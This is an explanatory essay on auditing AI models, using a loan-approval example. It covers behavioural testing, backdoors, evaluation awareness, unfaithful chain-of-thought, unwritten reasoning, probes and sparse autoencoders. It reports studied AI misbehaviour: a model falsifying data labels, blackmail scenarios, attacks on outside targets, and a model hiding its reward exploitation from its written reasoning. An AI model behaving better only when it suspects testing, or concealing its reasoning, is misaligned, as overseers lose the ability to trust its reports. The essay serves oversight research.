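Suppose one machine doubles a number and another squares it. Both return 0 when given 0 and 4 when given 2, so someone who tried only those two numbers would think the machines were the same. When given 3, the first returns 6 and the second returns 9.

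The test with 200 pairs could go wrong in the same way. One model might guess each applicant's ethnicity from the name and penalise the minority. Another might penalise any name that was rare in its training text. If all the minority names in the test were also rare, both models could produce the same 30 and 10 reversals. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The investigator can tell the two models apart by submitting rare majority names and common minority names, but only if she thinks of the second explanation. Further tests can rule out more explanations, but there will always be untested inputs for which the remaining ones might predict different outputs.

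(A machine that adds a number to itself and one that multiplies it by two agree on every input. No behavioural test could tell them apart, and for predicting outputs nobody would need one that could.)

Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find by testing. Someone might train the bank's model to approve any application that contains a certain phrase in the address field. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model could pass every ordinary test, because nobody would try that phrase by accident. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that output tests don't reliably find.

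### What a clean record proves

Suppose the investigator runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so she can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* tests without a failure is 3/*n*. A bank that processes a million applications a year could still have up to 1,000 failures, and ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

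The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the applications the model will receive. If all 3,000 tests were in English, the calculation gives no limit for applications in Turkish. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

Rare behaviour is a practical problem for developers too. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and OpenAI's card reports that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had an 84 percent chance of finding nothing. (When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs.)

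In Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, another model tried to draw out bad behaviour in about 4,100 sessions across some 2,100 scenarios. An audit of that size would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Anthropic says that no feasible number of sessions could characterise some behaviours well, and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations". It also lists gaps that better tests could fill, including very long conversations, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be done without breaking the rules.

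### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is probably in a test, whether or not it says so. This is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. A loan application doesn't usually reveal whether a bank or an auditor submitted it, but tests of dangerous or dishonest behaviour are harder to disguise because they often depend on a contrived situation, such as an executive's affair coming to light just before he wipes the AI.

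In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked. They showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked questions designed to reveal which was which. On average, given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models ranked the test as more test-like 76 percent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. These results don't measure how often models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. To study that, evaluators mostly rely on the chain of thought.

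Apollo Research has counted how often models write that they may be in a test. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also reports that in 48 percent of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, which is not the same as recognising a test of its conduct. Some of the later counts come from a report by the news site Forkast.

| Model | Samples with stated awareness of a test | Reported by |
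|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 14% | Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 43% in one comparison, 27.7% in another | Forkast; OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 16% | Forkast |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | OpenAI |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 suggest how much the count depends on the scenarios, settings and model version, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. Other tests give much lower numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six models with public weights answered questions from an honesty test, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few statements of awareness in its tasks, but cautions that models may recognise a test without saying so.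 Anthropic's tools for reading internal states, for instance, suggested that Claude Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

Developers and evaluators have already discounted some results for this reason. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios involving blackmail, murder and a false accusation. It said that the model had often recognised the tests and that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model was highly aware of being tested and Apollo had little time to test it.

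It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. But Apollo found that, for GPT-5, differences between the test scenarios explained the overall link between stated awareness and lower rates of covert behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

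Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had concluded that they weren't real, the 60 attacks would be weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. UK AISI doesn't yet know whether this was why it attacked. It points out that models in earlier incidents had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before attacking, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated may still attack real ones.

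Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is more realistic. UK AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in an existing testing tool. OpenAI also tried to make its tests realistic by replaying real tasks, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 0.76 percent of the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out the cases where either Astra or Sol had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain its better result.

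### Are outputs enough for an audit?

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

Auditors who see only a model's outputs find only the faults that their chosen inputs bring out. A developer who knows those inputs can train the model to give acceptable answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. These auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks the bank model's worst replies, they may be unable to tell whether the model has improved or the filter is hiding its faults. When they do find a fault, the main remedy available is more training on the failed examples, which may teach the model to handle those examples and little else.

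Inspection could also provide evidence that testing outputs cannot. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With outputs alone, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. If she could show that the model's activations contain no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal, she would have stronger grounds for expecting it not to pander in other conversations. This is hard to show, because a classifier may miss information that is present in another form. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

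Companies also worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious and leaves open which situations require access to more than a model's outputs.

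The critics now also point to evaluation awareness. Tests of outputs are faithful to practice only if the model treats the test like practice, and its outputs may not reveal whether it did. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. One of the main ways to look for evaluation awareness is to read the model's chain of thought, which an auditor who sees only outputs cannot do. Outside evaluators with more access don't always get to read it either. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning at all, so it compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

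## Asking the model: written reasoning and self-explanations

The easiest way to learn why the bank's model rejected an applicant is to read what it wrote. If the model reasons before it answers, the investigator can read its chain of thought. If the bank didn't keep that text, she can ask the model to explain its verdict afterwards. Either takes a few seconds and gives an explanation in plain language that the applicant can understand too, but that explanation may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision.

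### How a stated reason could be the real one

A chain of thought differs from a loan officer's recollection because the model computes its answer partly through the text. For example, a model may have to work out the monthly repayment on €15,000 and compare it with what the applicant has left after rent. If it can't do this in one pass through its layers, it has to write down intermediate figures and use them. Changing one of those figures could then change the decision.

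But the model has processed the whole form before it starts writing its reasoning. The district may already have made a rejection likely, and the reasoning may only give acceptable-sounding reasons for it. Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not reveal why it gave that answer, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026).

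An explanation that the model writes after its verdict cannot have caused the verdict. The explanation could still be faithful, because a model that continues the same conversation can use the activations it computed for the earlier text, including those that led to the verdict. The model could also make no use of those activations and write what loan officers generally write, since its training text contains many examples of people explaining their decisions. Either process might produce the sentence "her debts were too high for her income".

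### Planting a hint

To find out how often models leave out a real influence, researchers need cases in which they already know what the influence was. They create such cases by planting one:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B.
2. They ask it again and add a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer.
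4. They read the reasoning that led to C and check whether it mentions the hint.

In an early experiment of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) hid the hint in the layout of the prompt by reordering the options so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

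Those models came before the current kind, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of these newer models with hints that pointed to an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent, so someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases. Both models did better than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, none of whom mentioned the position of the stockings.

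Later work suggests that training models to reason makes their written reasoning more faithful, though not enough. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the comparison used only one type of hint, which appeals to a model's tendency to agree with people. The paper also cites evidence that what a model writes while thinking may be more faithful than what it tells the user.

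Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for this by looking for contradictions. Suppose someone asks a model whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and then, in a new conversation, whether B is a better risk than A. If it answers "yes" both times, citing income the first time and job security the second, at least one of those reasons probably didn't decide the answer. The paper found that reasoning models do better on such tests but are "still not entirely faithful".

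Hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, as Zaman and Srivastava warned in work cited by Barez and colleagues. A chain of thought that leaves out the professor's remark may be accurate about everything else. Macar and colleagues found that the remark usually biased many small steps, so it influenced the written reasoning without being mentioned.

The other weakness is that newer models follow planted hints less often, leaving researchers fewer cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that has learned to ignore remarks about professors may still be influenced by an applicant's district without mentioning it.

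### The case against relying on written reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only after someone has verified it. They set four requirements. The steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite could change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on a hidden factor. The steps must include every critical cause, though not every calculation. The steps should also follow proper standards of reasoning, though they apply this requirement less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly.

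A model's written reasoning and its explanations of itself can both misdescribe how it reached an answer. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds up the sides using 13 and gets the right perimeter, without correcting the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way that it didn't write down. A model may also use a shortcut but describe the textbook method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked how it had added two numbers.

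In another example, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, one of which produced the value 0.8, and ended at 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Someone reading only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation with a mistake in it.

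Barez and colleagues regard some of these failures as worse than others. Reasoning that hides the influence of a hint is misleading, because it describes a process that didn't determine the answer. The reasoning in the triangle example is partly useful. When a model leaves out a shortcut, the text may be incomplete without being false. They recommend that people keep using written reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them.

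They also tried to measure how many researchers rely on it for more than that. They collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model, GPT-4o, classify the claims. It found that in 21.7 percent of the papers, the method or safety argument needs the text to reflect the model's real computation. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 of 35. Because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, the exact percentages matter less than the conclusion that the practice is common.

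### Explanations that help to predict a model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether 18 models' explanations of their decisions help to predict what they decide in similar cases. If the bank's model correctly attributes its rejection of an applicant to her debts, someone who knows this explanation should be better at guessing the verdict on a similar applicant with lower debts. The models tested included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

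The questions came from seven public datasets and covered topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and whom a car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Each had two possible answers. After a model answered a question and explained its answer, the researchers picked a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Five other models acted as predictors, each guessing how the first model would answer the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs of cases.

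The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 75 percent of the time without the explanation and 82 percent with it, they have gained 7 of a possible 25 points, a score of 28 percent. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

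All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. In plain accuracy, the improvement was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. By subject, scores ranged from 6.0 percent on the accident dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that answers partly at random can't be perfectly predictable. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have scored 77.8 percent, while the explanations achieved 35.6 percent.

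A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The predictors did 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points worse, depending on the model family, even when the outside model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders don't.

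That reading is reasonable, but the outsiders' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, so the predictors mostly learned what any competent model would have said about a case with that answer. For the bank, much of a good self-explanation may be an educated guess about how loan decisions usually go.

The explanations sometimes misled the predictors. All five made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in about 6 to 9 percent of cases with the larger models, and in up to 15 percent with the smallest. In one accident dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

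A misleading explanation doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding a bias on purpose. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter most to the task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Suppose the bank's model rejects most people with high debts and also rejects a few people because of their district. If its explanations always cite debts, they will help someone predict its decisions for most applicants but will be false for those few. Mayne and colleagues measure how much explanations help on average, and say that this may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. An average is little help to a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination,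 because she wants to know about her own case. The study also tested models that had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour well but name the wrong cause if, for example, debts and districts are correlated in the data. Mayne and colleagues used real records to keep their cases realistic, and real records preserve such correlations. An investigator who can write her own test cases can remove them by varying debt and district independently.

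### Whether a model can observe its own states

The small advantage of self-explanations raises the question of whether a model can detect anything about its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The model also must not have inferred its description from its own earlier words.

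Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. He recorded its activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern representing dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern while it replied. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something, identify the concept, and report the injection before writing the word. Otherwise it might have inferred the injection from seeing "dust" in its own reply.

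At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable. This is good evidence that the model can sometimes detect an internal state, but it usually failed, even though Lindsey had told it what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

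The model's failures resemble human ones. When the pattern for "ocean" was injected, the model denied noticing anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In successful trials it named the right concept and often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that these descriptions may be confabulated. Training also made a difference, as some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests claimed to notice injected thoughts when there were none.

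Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for reasons afterwards. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on something about its earlier state as well as on the text. He had also deceived the model, much as Johansson and colleagues deceived people by swapping photographs.

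*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, examines which internal contents a model can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated which activation pattern makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

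They then split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Yet when the researchers swapped one concept for another in that part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the remainder, with a change of the same size, this happened in 5 percent of trials, and the effect disappeared when they held the word patterns fixed. The model therefore seems unable to report most of what it represents about a concept.

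A model can use information that it can't report. In one test, a model supplied an adjective where a passage called for one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the strongest word patterns. It did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. In the loan case, the district could likewise affect the verdict without the model being able to report it. Asking "Did the district matter?" might then make the district reportable for the first time, so the answer would partly reflect the question. Anthropic also reports that when researchers blocked the reportable part, Claude lost its more complex abilities but still conversed normally, so routine judgements may need that part very little.

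### More reasoning goes unwritten

Models can now solve much harder problems without writing down any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a student who is good at competitions about 40 minutes. The limit for the models UK AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

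OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting the next token in their initial training, which developers want anyway. Some changes to a model's design improve it further. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the same link. It also mentions reports that Astra is a "looped" model, meaning it can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token.

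OpenAI also studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Training with rewards and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. UK AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models leave things out when nobody asks them to.

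OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. UK AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

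For the bank, whether the model needs to write out its reasoning depends on how hard the task is. A fraud that takes days to plan probably still requires written notes. Judging one loan application is much easier, and a current model may be able to do it without writing anything, so even if it writes a page of reasoning, its verdict may not depend on that page.

### What to conclude from a self-explanation

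An investigator can treat a self-explanation as a hypothesis that takes little effort to get. If the model cites debts, she can submit the same form with lower debts and see whether the verdict changes. The chain of thought also shows which considerations the model added to its own input, which is useful to know even if others mattered more. But a stated motive isn't proof that the motive drove the model's behaviour. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, removing the sentences about survival from the models' reasoning hardly changed what they did. Anthropic has had to retract a claim it based on its models' reports about themselves.

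A reason's absence from the chain of thought is even weaker evidence. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the district influenced a verdict, and that the model mentions such influences a quarter of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and never mentions one that wasn't there. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the district, the probability falls only to 43 percent, so the bank can't clear itself by showing that the model never wrote about districts.

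Some signs should make her trust an explanation less:

- It predicts the wrong verdict when she changes the form. This is the most serious sign, although she has to repeat the test to rule out chance.
- The model gives a different reason each time she asks, or says "yes" to two questions that contradict each other.
- The reasoning contains an error that the answer doesn't reflect, or jumps to a conclusion that the steps don't support.
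- Her question suggested the answer, for example by naming the debts before the model had.
- The model describes what the decision felt like, or adds other details that nobody can check.

If a developer rewards or penalises a model for its written reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the parts that lower its reward. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not used for any product, in which the written reasoning had affected the model's rewards. At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2 percent of the times it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4 percent, and it was also cheating more often. In a comparable run in which the reasoning didn't affect the rewards, the model kept mentioning its cheating about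 as often as before. An investigator can't tell from the text whether the reasoning affected the model's rewards, so she should ask the developer how it trained the reasoning before relying on it.

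## Reading a model's internal states

A model may use an applicant's district without ever writing about it. If it does, its activations must carry some trace of the district. An investigator can record those activations, but they are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have three main ways to make such a list readable. A probe tests it for one property the investigator has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits it into features that nobody had to choose in advance, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it in English.

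### Probes

Suppose the investigator suspects that the model infers applicants' ethnic background. She collects 2,000 applications from people whose background she knows, runs the model on each, and records the activations of one layer at the last token before the verdict. She trains a probe on 1,500 of these recordings and tests it on the other 500.

The usual probe is little more than a weighted sum. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe has one weight for each number in *h*, plus a constant *b*, and estimates the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority as

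p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w·h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The rest of the formula adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 0.6 and the probability 65 percent. Training leaves the bank's model unchanged and adjusts only the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the known cases as well as possible.

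A probe with thousands of weights can fit 1,500 training examples almost perfectly even if their labels are random, so the investigator needs to test it on the other 500. That test may not be enough if the same surnames occur in both sets, because the probe could memorise which surnames belong to which group. She would then learn only that the activations contain the surname.

A control task tests for this. She tosses a coin for each surname to assign a label to everyone who has it, then trains a second probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by memorising surnames. Suppose the original probe reached 92 percent accuracy. If the second reaches 88 percent, the original may have done little more than memorise. If the second reaches only 55 percent, the activations more likely represent ethnic background itself. Researchers call the gap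 between the two scores selectivity.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the property. Testing this requires a different control, in which the property cannot help with the task. Researchers have trained language models on tasks for which verb tense, for example, was useless, and found that probes could often detect the tense anyway. Similarly, a model that has learned to process names well will probably represent what they suggest about ethnicity, whether or not this affects its loan decisions.

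A probe may also have learned the wrong property. If most of the minority applicants in her sample live in the same few districts, a probe for ethnicity may actually be detecting district, and she should test it on minority applicants who live elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists probes and SAEs among the methods that can give plausible results even on networks with random weights.

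### Superposition

An investigator can use probes to find only what she thinks to look for. To find out what else a model represents, she could look at its neurons one by one, collect the texts that activate each one most strongly, and see what those texts have in common. Early attempts were discouraging. One neuron in an image-recognition model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

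The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. It can do this by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of numbers, instead of a number of its own. With two numbers, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but three can be spaced 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −½, which the network can treat as zero. If two features are active together at that strength, each measures only ½, and if all three are active, they cancel out.

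So the arrangement works as long as few features are active at the same time. With thousands of numbers instead of two, far more directions can be almost at right angles to one another, so the features interfere much less. But each neuron takes part in many features, which makes it hard for an investigator to interpret on its own.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network with two features and two neurons could store each feature as a mixture of both neurons. Both neurons would then look polysemantic, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

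### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE tries to recover the features from the jumble. It is a second, much simpler network with a long list of candidate features, perhaps 100,000, each with its own direction. For every activation *h*, it computes how strongly each feature is present, multiplies each direction by that strength, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *ĥ*. A basic version has this training loss, which should be as small as possible:

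loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths *f* of all the features, which are never negative, and λ sets how heavily this sum counts. Without the second part, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation and nobody could read the result. (The directions have a fixed length, or the SAE could cheat by making them longer and the strengths smaller.)

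If an activation consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, the SAE could rebuild it perfectly as 3 units of a feature pointing along the first number and 4 units of another pointing along the second. It could also use 5 units of a single feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Training doesn't require that feature to mean anything to a person, so someone, or more often another language model, has to look at the texts that activate it most strongly and propose a label, such as "poor neighbourhoods". To check the label, researchers use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new text. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes, this check can't distinguish a correct label from one that merely correlates with it. A feature that responds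 to tower blocks might be labelled "poor neighbourhoods" and pass the check until the bank expands to a city where rich people live in tower blocks.

SAEs can also miss concepts that were rare in their training text, so an investigator who finds no "ethnicity" feature can't conclude that the model ignores ethnicity.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple probes trained directly on a model's activations were better at recognising harmful requests to a chatbot than probes that used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), especially for kinds of requests missing from the training examples. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority. By December it had moved away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering", towards problems on which it could measure progress. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Stanford researcher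 Chris Potts notes that SAEs also did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering it towards them.

These results matter most to someone who already knows what she is looking for and has labelled examples of it. An investigator who suspects that the model rejects people because of their ethnicity should start with a probe. If she doesn't know why it rejects people, she has nothing to train a probe on, but even an incomplete list of active features may give her an idea.

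### Are the neurons already readable?

SAEs are worth the trouble mainly if the neurons themselves are unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues that neurons are mostly readable. He rejects some of the original evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped to find.

Cammarata thinks the things that share a neuron are usually related, because during training a neuron comes to detect new things connected to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. In the superposition account, as Cammarata describes it, a network that runs out of neurons assigns unrelated things to the same neuron simply because they don't interfere, so it would be pointless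 to ask why they share one.

His best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. When he retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room made neurons hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret, but their neurons only became less specific. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

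His evidence for language models is less complete. A modern neuron can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By its most generous measure, an OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or three.

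In a more technical follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neurons at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

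That comparison is a fairly easy test. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the broader description "American places" would also separate most of its passages from random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, which suggests that the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do.

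inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and looked at the number of neurons as well as the share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share a model needs per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of how it processed a thousand-token loan application would have to cover some 286 million neuron activations, even if every one of them had a perfect label.

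Other researchers study what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a small Llama model that responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and one of the Gospels. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

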